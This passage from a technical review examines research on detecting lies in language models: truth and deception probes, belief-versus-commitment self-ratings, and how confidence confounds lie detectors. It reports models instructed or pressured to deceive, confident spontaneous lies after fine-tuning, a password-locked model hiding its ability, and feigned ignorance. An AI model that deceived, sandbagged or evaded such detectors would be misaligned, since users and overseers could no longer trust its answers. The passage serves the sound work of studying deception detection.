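They also built a recognition direction without choosing words, by taking the difference in means between questions about real and invented subjects. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made the model abstain less. But the refusal direction still came from the word lists, not from activations during refusals. The two recognition directions had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, although both separated real from invented subjects almost perfectly. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether a direction will steer the model.

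The steering results also count against a complete separation. Adding the recognition direction built from words reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% on 100 questions about invented subjects, and caused no abstentions on 50 questions about real ones. Steering with this direction rotated 15° towards the refusal direction raised abstention compared with no steering, from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on plausible ones. These figures don't show that the rotation helped, because they don't compare the rotated direction with the original. In a smaller test on 20 invented subjects, the model abstained 17 times with the original direction and 18 with the rotated one.

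One result appears to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' findings. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times in the same small Gemma chat model, and abstention didn't change. Their feature was in layer 22, after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that retrieve facts, whereas the feature that changed abstention in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments was in the middle layers. A late feature may represent a name as unfamiliar without affecting recall.

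Luikham found a similar split between detecting and steering deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. A probe at the last token of the prompt could barely predict whether the reply would be deceptive (AUROC 0.60), while a probe on the reply's tokens reached 0.98. Yet directions from the last prompt token worked best for steering. A low cosine similarity between a detector of known answers and an honesty direction therefore wouldn't rule out an effect of honesty steering on the circuit.

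### When a probe and an answer disagree

Probes that separate true from false statements sometimes give the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Representation Engineering* counted such a gap as dishonesty, but it can also arise because the model or the probe is unsure. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) measured how often each happens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which predate chat training. They compared the probabilities that the model's output and a linear probe gave to the correct answer, and sorted each probability into low, middle or high, with cutoffs at one third and two thirds.

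| Type of disagreement | Model's output on the correct answer | Probe on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model confabulation | Low | Middle |
| "Deception" | Low | High |
| Heterogeneity | Middle, or high | High, or middle |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and a probe assigns 0.55 to the right answer. The probe counts as correct and the model as wrong, but the probe's output is close to chance, so the disagreement is classed as confabulation. It would count as "deception" only if the probe also assigned a high probability to its answer. Liu and colleagues put the word in quotation marks because such a disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for a lie.

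A chart shows the share of each category without exact figures. Confabulation and heterogeneity made up most disagreements on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and SciQ (science questions). "Deception" was significant only on CREAK (true and false claims), where the probes also made many confident errors.

On CREAK, GPT-J's own answers were 50.4% correct, which is chance, while its probe was 71.0% correct. Even this gap may simply mean that the model failed to use the prompt, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the result. The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled answers too, its own answers became more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and CREAK, but not on BoolQ.

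Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration, meaning that their probabilities matched how often they were right. The models' own probabilities were poorly calibrated outside SciQ. The probes also missed some information the models could use. On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% correct and its probe's were 88.6%, but a weighted average of their predictions was 90.5% correct. Adding the model's output shouldn't have helped if the probe had captured all the model's knowledge and the output only distorted it.

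These results show that a truth probe disagreeing with a model's answer is weak evidence of a lie unless the probe and the answer are both confident and the model can do the task. They come from two small models that had no instruction or incentive to lie, so they don't show that lying is rare in current chat models.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe with only two labels must assign one of them to every statement, even those the model has no information about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third label, "neither", for such statements. They wrote statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested 16 open-weight models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

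Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence, even though the researchers let those probes withhold a label when the score was ambiguous. A score far from the boundary on a truth direction therefore doesn't show that the model has any knowledge of the claim.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", each against the other two. In their best probe, the directions for "true" and "false" had an effective rank of 1.93. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the directions would have a cosine of −1 and an effective rank of 1, whereas directions at right angles would have an effective rank of 2. On the usual definition of effective rank, 1.93 corresponds to a cosine of roughly −0.5. The paper concludes that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

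The third label could produce this cosine by itself. If the average activations for the three groups form a triangle with equal sides, the direction that separates each group from the other two runs from the centre of the triangle to that group's corner. These directions are 120° apart, so the cosine between any two of them is −0.5. Truth and falsehood are symmetrical in this triangle, and a single axis still separates them if the "neither" statements are left out. The result is therefore better evidence for a third signal than for an asymmetry between the first two.

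That third signal may be the one Ferrando and colleagues found, because every "neither" statement contains invented names. A probe could identify these statements by their unfamiliar names without detecting anything about truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their synthetic statements may not show how models represent real gaps in their knowledge. A better test would use familiar names in claims the model can't settle, such as whether Bournemouth is England's 29th largest city.

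The choice of probe also affected steering. The researchers moved the activations just before the last part of a statement and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. The size of this difference was 0.44 standard deviations for the "true" direction from their best probe and 0.16 for a difference in means. If an honesty direction built as a difference in means has a weak steering effect, the method may be part of the reason.

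### Correctness probes on new tasks

A correctness probe that tracked a general representation of truth should work on questions of any kind. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Most of their main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, and two other small models behaved similarly.

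Probes trained on general-knowledge questions worked on other general-knowledge questions but did much worse on biology or mathematics. The cosine similarity between two datasets' probes was usually below 0.5, but exceeded 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ, two similar sets of factual questions. The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title overstates the result, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Cosine similarity explained only about a third of the variation in how well the probes transferred.

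Training a probe on more tasks helped only if they included the task it was tested on. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset alone. A probe trained on all seven did almost as well as the probes trained on single datasets, so one direction can work for several tasks if the training data includes examples of each.

On new tasks, probes with the ordinary threshold accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers and only 52% of right ones. If half of a model's answers were right, about 60% of those the probe accepted would be right (0.52 / 0.86), compared with 50% if it accepted everything. With a more cautious method for choosing the threshold, the probes accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

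Known-answer representations could explain part of this pattern. A model usually answers a general-knowledge question correctly when it recognises the subject, so a probe that tracks recognition would also predict correctness on similar questions. The same probe would predict correctness poorly in arithmetic, where the numbers are all familiar and errors come from the calculation. Azizian and colleagues didn't test this, but a researcher could do so by removing the recognition features from the activations, retraining the probes, and checking whether transfer between the factual datasets falls.

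### How an honesty instruction could work through the circuit

An instruction to be honest might make a model more cautious in general by strengthening its "can't answer" features. In the invented sum above, suppose the instruction adds 0.5 to every total. The total for Jordan rises from −1.5 to −1.0, and the model still answers. The total for Karpathy rises from −0.3 to +0.2, so the model now abstains instead of inventing a paper. The total for Batkin rises from +2 to +2.5, and the model still abstains.

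The effect looks selective because the push added abstention only for the half-familiar subject, even though it was the same for all three. A push of 2 would make the model abstain about Jordan too, so a researcher could vary the strength and check whether the model also starts abstaining about well-known subjects.

Declining to name a paper by Karpathy is still more honest than inventing one, and an honest model would probably use this circuit to decline. But pushing a model toward abstaining in this way would not make it admit what it knows.

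If the honest training examples were mostly about familiar subjects, an honesty direction might instead strengthen the known-answer features and make the model invent more answers. The table compares the replies each change would probably produce.

| Situation | More honesty | Stronger "can't answer" features | Stronger known-answer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the capital of Australia and has orders to say "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "Sydney" or "I'm not sure" | "Sydney" |
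| The model knows the capital and has orders to feign ignorance | "Canberra" | "I'm not sure" | Possibly "Canberra" |
| The user asks about Michael Batkin's sport | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | An invented sport |

No single row separates all three explanations, but only honesty produces the combination of "Canberra", "Canberra" and "I don't know". Herbster and colleagues found that steering produced the largest gains on MASK for facts that the model knew or that the prompt supplied, which is some evidence against the "can't answer" explanation.

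A more direct test would intervene on the circuit. A researcher would record the "can't answer" and known-answer features under a neutral prompt, then hold them at those values while giving the honesty instruction. Suppose the instruction normally raises abstention on half-familiar subjects from 20% to 60%, but only to 25% with the features fixed. Then 35 of the 40 points depend on the circuit. Suppose it also raises true answers from 10% to 70% when the model is told to lie about familiar facts, and still raises them to 65% with the features fixed. Only 5 of those 60 points would depend on the circuit, so the instruction must be replacing lies with the truth in some other way. If true answers instead stayed near 10% with the features fixed, the apparent gain in honesty would be mostly a change in the known-answer circuit.

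## Confident lies, hedged truths and feigned ignorance

The damage from a confidence confound depends on how confident models are when they lie. If lies usually sounded less sure than honest answers, a detector that tracked confidence would often identify them without detecting dishonesty itself, but it would miss lies that sounded just as sure. Asad and colleagues studied this by having models rate each of their own answers in two ways.

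### Separate ratings for belief and commitment

In their experiments, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer with a short defence, and then rates the answer twice in the same reply. The belief rating is how likely the answer is to be factually correct. The commitment rating is how confidently the model could defend the answer if challenged, based on how coherent and persuasive its reasoning is, whether or not the answer is true. Each scale has ten categories, which the researchers convert to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. They subtract belief from commitment to get the gap between them.

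The system prompt comes in five versions:

- **Neutral:** reason and answer.
- **Persuasive:** give the correct answer as confidently and persuasively as possible.
- **Plain falsehood:** give a wrong answer and state it plainly.
- **Credible falsehood:** give a wrong answer that appears honest.
- **Inflated falsehood:** do the same with maximum certainty and no hedging, and report the highest confidence category that the model can justify.

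The questions are 100 two-option ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench in which the model has a motive to mislead someone, and 334 items from MASK. The main models are the open-weight Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. GPT-5-Nano reads the reasoning and the answer without seeing the two ratings, and flags deceptive replies. Its flags matched human labels fairly well (F1 of 0.92 for deceptive replies), but it agreed with three other AI judges on only 70–82% of replies.

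### How the instruction to lie changes confidence

On ThoughtCrime, the plain falsehood instruction lowered Qwen's reported belief by 0.813 and its commitment by 0.537. The table lists Qwen's average changes from its neutral answers to the same questions, with belief first and commitment second.

| Instruction | ThoughtCrime | DeceptionBench | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | −0.81, −0.54 | −0.53, −0.36 | −0.44, −0.21 |
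| Credible falsehood | −0.73, −0.35 | −0.52, −0.22 | −0.49, −0.15 |
| Inflated falsehood | −0.76, +0.03 | −0.52, +0.11 | −0.49, +0.15 |

Belief falls by a similar amount under each lying instruction, but the change in commitment depends on the instruction and can reverse sign. If the lies in a training set came from the plain instruction, the honest examples would have higher commitment than the lies, whereas with the inflated instruction they would have slightly lower commitment on two of the three benchmarks. If activations represent commitment, these two training sets would tilt the honesty direction in opposite ways, even with the same model and questions.

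However, the increase under the inflated instruction may not mean much. The instruction is to report high confidence, and the reply format labels the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence". Qwen may simply have applied the instruction to the field with the matching name. Every version of the prompt also includes a statement that an answer can be highly defensible but unlikely to be true, which encourages a gap between the ratings.

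### Lies without an instruction to lie

On ThoughtCrime, the models almost never deceived unless the prompt asked for a falsehood. DeceptionBench and MASK pressure the model, and under the neutral prompt GPT-5-Nano flagged 11–57% of replies on DeceptionBench and 8–27% on MASK as deceptive. Asad and colleagues call this emergent deception. GPT-OSS produced too few cases to analyse. The results for Qwen and GLM under the neutral prompt are below, again with belief first.

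| | Replies not flagged | Flagged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.35, 0.56 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.26, 0.46 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.61 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.57 |

Commitment is lower than belief in unflagged replies and higher than belief in flagged ones. The prompt wording was the same for both groups, so it can't explain this reversal. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern.

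The MASK results are easier to interpret than those from DeceptionBench, where many answers are advice rather than factual claims. In one example, Qwen had to sell a counterfeit luxury product. It advised describing the product's looks without naming a brand, then rated this advice 0.75 for commitment and 0.05 for belief. Advice isn't true or false, so the low belief rating may reflect disapproval.

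Few of Qwen's spontaneous lies expressed high commitment. In a subset of the flagged replies, 5% on DeceptionBench and 8% on MASK fell into the top two commitment categories. The persuasive prompt raised these figures to 29% and 21%, although it includes an instruction to answer correctly.

Training can have a similar effect. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical choices, with no instruction to deceive and no confidence ratings in the data. Under the neutral prompt, high commitment became much more common in the same subset, rising to 40% on DeceptionBench and 37% on MASK, while average belief over all replies hardly changed. A detector that relies on lower commitment to identify lies could therefore become less accurate after fine-tuning.

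The fine-tuned model still labelled 95–99% of its deceptive replies as deceptive. But when it was shown two of its own replies to a DeceptionBench question, one deceptive and one not, in 74% of cases it predicted that it would give the deceptive one, up from 31% before fine-tuning.

### How lies sound to readers

To measure how certain the answers sounded, which the commitment rating doesn't capture, Asad and colleagues collected 231 ratings from student annotators and converted them to a scale from 1 to 10. Replies that the annotators considered deceptive averaged 7.4, and those they considered non-deceptive averaged 7.9. The difference is about a fifth of a step on the annotators' original five-point scale, so the replies they considered deceptive sounded almost as certain as the others.

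The model's commitment rating correlated only weakly with how confident a reply sounded (r = 0.32). Commitment accounts for about 10% of the variance in perceived confidence, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

Annotators also compared pairs of deceptive replies and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking or decision. They chose the reply with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons (37 of 47, 95% confidence interval 64–89%). Each pair contained one reply from the original Qwen and one from the fine-tuned version, so other differences between the two models could have contributed to this result.

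### Low reported belief as a lie detector

A simple detector treats replies with lower belief ratings as more suspicious. Asad and colleagues report AUROCs of up to 0.99 for induced deception and 0.89 for emergent deception, though the detector misses some models with trained-in backdoors because they give their false answers high belief ratings. On emergent deception, the AUROCs on DeceptionBench and MASK were 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Using low commitment as the signal instead gave lower AUROCs in all four cases, from 0.56 to 0.73.

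The figure of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because it pools replies from all five prompts. It comes from GPT-OSS on ThoughtCrime, where GPT-5-Nano flagged none of the 195 replies to the neutral and persuasive prompts and all but about 3 of the 290 replies to the falsehood prompts. A detector that knew only whether the prompt had asked for a falsehood would rank every flagged reply above the 195 and tie with the other 3, which gives an AUROC of

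(195 + 0.5 × 3) / 198 = 0.99

so this result doesn't show that low belief detects anything beyond the instruction.

The figures for emergent deception don't have this problem, but the labels may not be fully independent of the belief ratings, because GPT-5-Nano reads the model's reasoning word for word and that reasoning sometimes discusses the rating. In one example, GPT-OSS wrote a blog post claiming that birds are surveillance drones after judging the claim incorrect and selecting the lowest belief category in its reasoning. GPT-5-Nano's instructions say not to flag a reply merely for low reported belief, but the ratings may still influence its labels.

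To check that the models weren't just echoing an instruction to be wrong, the researchers asked for a new belief rating in a fresh conversation containing only the question and the answer. For replies to the neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM gave flagged answers average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81. Low belief therefore doesn't depend on the original context. However, GLM's P(True) averaged 0.57 to 0.89 on flagged answers, including those to the falsehood prompts, while its ratings in words averaged 0.17 to 0.56.

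Asad and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports like these do not establish what a model internally believes. The commitment ratings also do not show that a model would keep defending its answer, because nobody challenged it.

Token probabilities measure confidence without relying on self-reports. Instructions to lie made GPT-OSS's next-token predictions more uncertain in most comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.23 nats of entropy. On ThoughtCrime, they made Qwen's predictions less uncertain, by 0.06 to 0.14 nats. If an honesty direction partly tracks this uncertainty, it could make lies look more suspicious in one model and less suspicious in another.

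### Probes for recognising deception

Asad and colleagues also looked for evidence of deception in activations. They asked Qwen and GPT-OSS whether their own earlier replies were deceptive, and trained linear probes on the activations just before the verdict to predict whether GPT-5-Nano had flagged the reply as deceptive. With only the answer and its defence visible, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, slightly better than the models' stated verdicts (0.88 and 0.92). The activations therefore contain the information needed to judge a finished reply.

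The researchers then applied the same directions for recognising deception to activations recorded while the models were writing. They averaged the activations over each reply and compared pairs of replies to the same question, one flagged and one not. The directions ranked the flagged reply higher in 66–69% of pairs. This was no better than random directions, 5% of which reached at least 73% on Qwen and 82% on GPT-OSS.

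Random directions can do this well because the two replies in a pair differ in other ways. For example, the largest component of the averaged activations tracked reply length, so many directions will partly separate long replies from short ones. On GPT-OSS, the recognition directions scored about as well on pairs with the same label but different prompts, so the prompt alone could explain their performance.

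This is only weak evidence that models don't represent deception while they write, because averaging over a whole reply could hide a signal confined to a few tokens. The result is more useful as a warning about baselines. When a probe detects lies in freely written text with an AUROC of 0.8, researchers should compare that score with the scores of random directions as well as with 0.5.

### Scoring whether hedges match uncertainty

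Researchers studying honest doubt need to know whether a hedge matches the model's uncertainty. The faithfulness score from Yona and colleagues, 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|, compares how sure an answer sounds (decisiveness) with how consistently the model gives it (confidence). In the examples below, the decisiveness values are invented, and confidence comes from 20 more answers to a neutral prompt.

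| What the model's samples say | Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 say Canberra | "Canberra." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 of 20 say Bournemouth | "Probably Bournemouth." | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All 20 say Canberra | "Possibly Canberra." | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All 20 say Canberra | "Sydney, without question." | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The neutral prompt is essential for the last row. If the model were also told to lie when producing the 20 further answers, all 20 would be Sydney, its confidence in Sydney would be 1.0, and the lie would get a perfect score. Yona and colleagues didn't face this problem because they used ordinary factual questions that gave the models no reason to lie.

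Each model's answers are divided into ten groups by confidence, and its overall score is the average of the ten group averages. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest group, 0.15 in the next and 0.95 in the highest, for an overall score of 0.5. Without special instructions, five GPT and Gemini models available in 2024 scored 0.52 to 0.57, because they never hedged. When they were prompted to hedge if unsure, the highest score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra.

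*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.52 to 0.60 for three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Across the two papers, models without special training score about 0.5 to 0.7.

A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can score well above 0.5, the score both papers treat as standard for such a model. A model that answered every question with "possibly", at a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by 0.45 in the lowest and highest confidence groups and by 0.05 in the middle ones, giving an average error of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. The 0.5 figure is correct for a model that always sounds certain, or that switches at random between complete certainty and complete doubt. A score of 0.70 is therefore not enough to show that hedges follow confidence. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation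 between decisiveness and confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt.

Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and added a hedge to match how well the answers agreed, such as "likely" for agreement between 55% and 70%. They then fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. Scores rose to between 0.59 and 0.79, and the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The best scores are only slightly above what a model would get by always saying "possibly", so the correlation between wording and confidence would be a better test.

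In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call faithful uncertainty a form of honesty and cite evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better. They also warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Its hedges would then depend on how familiar the subject is rather than how uncertain the model is, much like the known-answer form of the confound.

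### "I don't know" from a model that knows

A false "I don't know" is dishonest on the strict definition, but the measures above largely miss it. Yona and colleagues exclude replies that don't give an answer, since there is no claim to score. Such replies made up about 1% of the total without special instructions and 10% with the instruction to hedge. The belief rating has a similar problem, because it isn't clear what it would mean for "I'm not sure" to be factually correct. None of Asad and colleagues' five prompts tells the model to hide what it knows, and GPT-5-Nano doesn't label plain refusals.

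Unnecessary hedging is a milder form of the same mismatch. When Yona and colleagues asked models to express uncertainty, the models sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently. These replies show no sign of intent to mislead, so they are probably poor training examples for detecting deliberate concealment.

Some experiments come close to inducing feigned ignorance:

- Herbster and colleagues told models to deflect questions about their mistakes, but a vague reply about a mistake is not quite a claim of ignorance.
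- Wang and colleagues' password-locked model hid its mathematical ability, but they measured accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a feigned "I don't know" from a deliberately wrong answer.
- Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma into declining to answer a question about a famous basketball player, but the steering may have removed its access to the answer.

Training could cause false ignorance by accident. Yona and colleagues (2026) warn that teaching a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it knows would make it express uncertainty it doesn't have. They present this as a risk rather than an experimental result.

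A direct experiment could start by asking the model each question 20 times under a neutral prompt. The researcher would keep the questions the model always gets right and those where its answers vary widely. For both kinds, the model would then give either a firm answer or the fixed reply "I'm not sure", with instructions to do so where necessary.

| | Firm answer | "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|
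| The model knows | Honest | Dishonest |
| The model doesn't know | Dishonest | Honest |

A detector of whether the model knows the answer would be right about the firm answers and wrong about every "I'm not sure". A detector of confident wording would be right only when the model knows the answer. No weighted sum of the two could classify all four cells correctly, because honesty here depends on whether knowledge and wording match. A linear probe could succeed only if the activations also contained a separate signal for that match, or for something correlated with it, such as the instruction to pretend. To rule out the instruction as the explanation, researchers would need honest replies given under equally strong instructions.

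### Which kinds of answer have data

These experiments provide much better data for some cells of the honesty and confidence grid than for others.

| Cell | Available data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | Neutral replies that GPT-5-Nano did not flag, and consistent answers without hedges | An answer that isn't flagged may still be a firm guess |
| Confident lie | Replies to the inflated falsehood prompt, and some spontaneous lies | High commitment often comes from an instruction to report it |
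| Honest doubt | Hedged answers from the models that Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned | The training may teach set phrases, and the models have no reason to lie |
| Feigned ignorance | Unnecessary hedges, deflections and steered refusals | It is often unclear whether the model knows the answer or is trying to hide it |

The data for the first two cells come from the same models and questions, but the data for honest doubt come from different ones. A probe trained on this mixture could learn to distinguish the models' writing styles or the questions' subjects. All four kinds of answer should come from one model, on questions matched for subject and difficulty.

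## Testing lie probes for dependence on confidence

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) found that lying raises the entropy of a language model's next-token predictions, according to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A probe trained to detect lies could therefore be detecting uncertain predictions instead.

Researchers can test whether a lie probe depends on confidence by removing the effect of confidence from the probe's scores or direction. They can also build test examples in which confidence and honesty vary independently, which takes more work but gives clearer answers.

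### Removing confidence by calculation

Residualisation removes from a probe's score whatever a second variable predicts. Let s be the score and c a measure of confidence. A regression finds the line a + bc that best predicts s, and subtracting it leaves the residual:

s′ = s − (a + bc)

In the earlier worked example, honesty H was +1 or −1, confidence C was +2 for firm texts and −2 for hedged ones, and the confounded detector's score was 2H − 2C. If the four kinds of text are equally common, regressing the score on C gives a = 0 and b = −2, so the residual is 2H. Using the residual as the score raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 1.

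The AUROC goes up because confidence was hurting the detector on this balanced test set. It falls only when confidence helped separate honest from dishonest texts. An AUROC that barely changes is therefore weak evidence that a probe ignores confidence, so researchers should also report how strongly the probe's score varies with confidence.

Projection changes the direction itself. If d is the honesty direction and u is a confidence direction of length 1, the new direction is

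d′ = d − (d · u)u

The confounded detector has d = (2, −2), where the first number is the honesty component and the second is the confidence component. With u = (0, 1), d · u is −2 and d′ is (2, 0), which has only an honesty component.

This works because u contains only confidence. Suppose a researcher instead found u by contrasting confident truths with hedged lies. These differ by 2 in honesty and 4 in confidence, so u is (2, 4)/√20, or about (0.45, 0.89). Projecting this u out of a perfect honesty direction, (1, 0), gives (0.8, −0.4).

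| Text | Score before projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Confident truth | +1 | 0 |
| Hedged truth | +1 | +1.6 |
| Confident lie | −1 | −1.6 |
| Hedged lie | −1 | 0 |

The detector had classified every text correctly, but now it can't distinguish a confident truth from a hedged lie. Residualisation can cause a similar failure when honesty and confidence are correlated in the test set, because the regression attributes part of the effect of honesty to confidence. In both cases, the remedy is to estimate the effect of confidence only from equally honest texts, such as firm and hedged versions of the same true statement.

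Even a direction that tracks only confidence can carry evidence of dishonesty, because overstating one's certainty is dishonest under the strict definition. Projecting out this direction is safer for lies like "Sydney", where the claim itself contradicts what the model believes.

Projection may also leave some information about confidence in the score. A model can represent confidence along several directions, and the score along d′ can still correlate with confidence if activations along d′ and u vary together. Researchers therefore need to test d′ on examples where they know both honesty and confidence.

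### Entropy in four Gemma models

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested the entropy explanation on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It used three datasets: factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, role-play that called for deception, and replies that contradicted the model's belief. The probes used the activations at the last token of each reply.

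The paper set its criteria in advance. If the probes were detecting entropy, their scores should correlate with it above 0.8, and removing entropy should lower AUROC by more than 0.10. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the largest absolute correlation was 0.454, and the largest drop in AUROC was 0.004. The direction of the correlation also varied. Deceptive replies had higher entropy in only half of the combinations, so Dombrowski and Corlouer's finding doesn't hold consistently for this measure.

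Even the correlation of 0.454 may not come from the probe responding to entropy. In that combination, the average entropy of honest and deceptive replies differed by 0.98 standard deviations. With equal numbers of each, a perfect lie label would itself have a correlation with entropy of about

0.98 / √(0.98² + 4) = 0.44

which is almost the measured value. The same calculation gives 0.32 for the 27-billion-parameter model on the belief dataset, where the measured correlation was 0.321. A good lie detector would produce these correlations without using entropy at all.

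The result is good evidence that these probes aren't detecting this kind of entropy, but weak evidence about hedging or internal uncertainty. The paper measured entropy with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer's activations as if that layer were the last. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the average entropy was above 10. An entropy of 11 corresponds to an even spread over about 60,000 tokens if the unit is nats, or 2,000 if it is bits. Such a flat distribution probably means that the next-word prediction hasn't formed by that layer, which is different from the model being uncertain about its answer.

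Measuring entropy at the last token of a reply is also a problem, because the model has already given its answer and is now predicting whether and how the text continues. "Bournemouth." and "Possibly Bournemouth." could have the same entropy at that token, even though only the second is hedged.

### Pirates, robots and the choice of layer

The same paper tested whether a probe trained on ordinary replies still works when the model writes in an unusual style. The system prompt told the model to answer either honestly or falsely and to write like a pirate, Shakespeare, a small child, an academic, a robot or a poet, or to use slang or sarcasm. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies.

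This tests the probe's validity, meaning whether it measures deception. A deception score should not depend on speaking style, such as talking like a pirate. Without a style instruction, the AUROCs were 0.99 or higher. Averaged over the eight styles, they fell to 0.652, 0.759 and 0.609 for the models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the model with 27 billion.

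The paper first attributes this collapse to the largest model following style instructions so well that the instructions overwrite the features the probe uses. But the 0.485 comes from layer 27. In a later experiment, the same kind of probe at layer 34, also trained only on ordinary replies, averaged about 0.92 over the same eight styles. For the robotic style, the AUROC was 0.429 at layer 27 and 0.998 at layer 34. The largest model therefore still contained a usable signal, so the 0.485 doesn't support a general claim that larger models are harder to probe.

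The layer may not be the only difference between the two experiments. The 4-billion-parameter model's average also rose, from 0.76 to 0.91, even though the paper mentions a change of layer only for the largest model.

Beyond the first 30% of each model's layers, every probe scored above 0.996 on ordinary replies, so tiny differences determined which layer ranked best. A developer who chose a layer by these scores could easily pick one whose probe fails when the style changes.

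More varied training data helped too. The researcher added pirate, academic, robotic and poetic replies to the training set and tested the new probes on the other four styles. The average AUROC on those unseen styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.921 to 0.983 in the largest one.

The paper's suggestion that narrowly trained probes rely partly on hedging is an interpretation, since none of the eight styles is hedged or confident wording. If anything, the lies in the few printed examples sound confident. One opens with "Absolutely!" and another insists that the highway in Bob Dylan's album title is "Route 66, absolutely".

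Another check used a classifier based only on the words of the replies. If lies contained many more hedges, the classifier should have distinguished them from honest replies, but its AUROC was about 0.55 for the two smaller models and below 0.5 for the two larger ones. This is only weak evidence against hedging as the main cue, because a score below 0.5 suggests a flaw in the baseline. For example, the classifier may have learned the words of a question from one reply and then been tested on the opposite reply to the same question.

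### Lies that failed

Between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive in the factual dataset still contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. These replies can be used to test a probe, since one that detects false statements should give them lower scores than successful lies.

The probes distinguished successful and failed lies from honest replies about equally well. In the largest model, the AUROC against honest replies was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it was 0.998 and 0.999. The paper concludes that the probes detect the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to follow it, whether or not the reply is false.

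The labels are imperfect because they came from a simple text match. One reply that correctly named World War II was labeled a successful lie because it didn't contain the string "WWII". But such mistakes would have to be very common to explain why the two groups score almost the same.

The style results need the same caution. A probe that still works on unseen styles may have learned a more robust representation of the instruction. Such a probe could ignore confidence completely without being a detector of false statements.

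### Making a false answer the likely one

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared truth and falsehood under the same instructions. They told Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered each question once as the persona and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 replies in total.

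In these original conversations, a probe can identify the false replies from the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both replies follow the persona's system prompt, so that a probe that responds to the prompt no longer has an advantage.

They also built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against a different confound:

- **Likelihood:** The model plays a game that gives points for wrong answers and sees mostly wrong answers in the earlier rounds. The next wrong answer is then more likely than the right one in every pair.
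- **Persona belief:** The system prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but doesn't require the reply to agree with her.
- **Compliance:** The system prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The wrong answer has them, and the right answer has round ones.

Likelihood is the closest of these to confidence, since it measures how strongly the model expects particular words. In the original conversations, the honest reply was more likely than the false one in 83% of pairs, so a probe could learn to treat likely text as honest.

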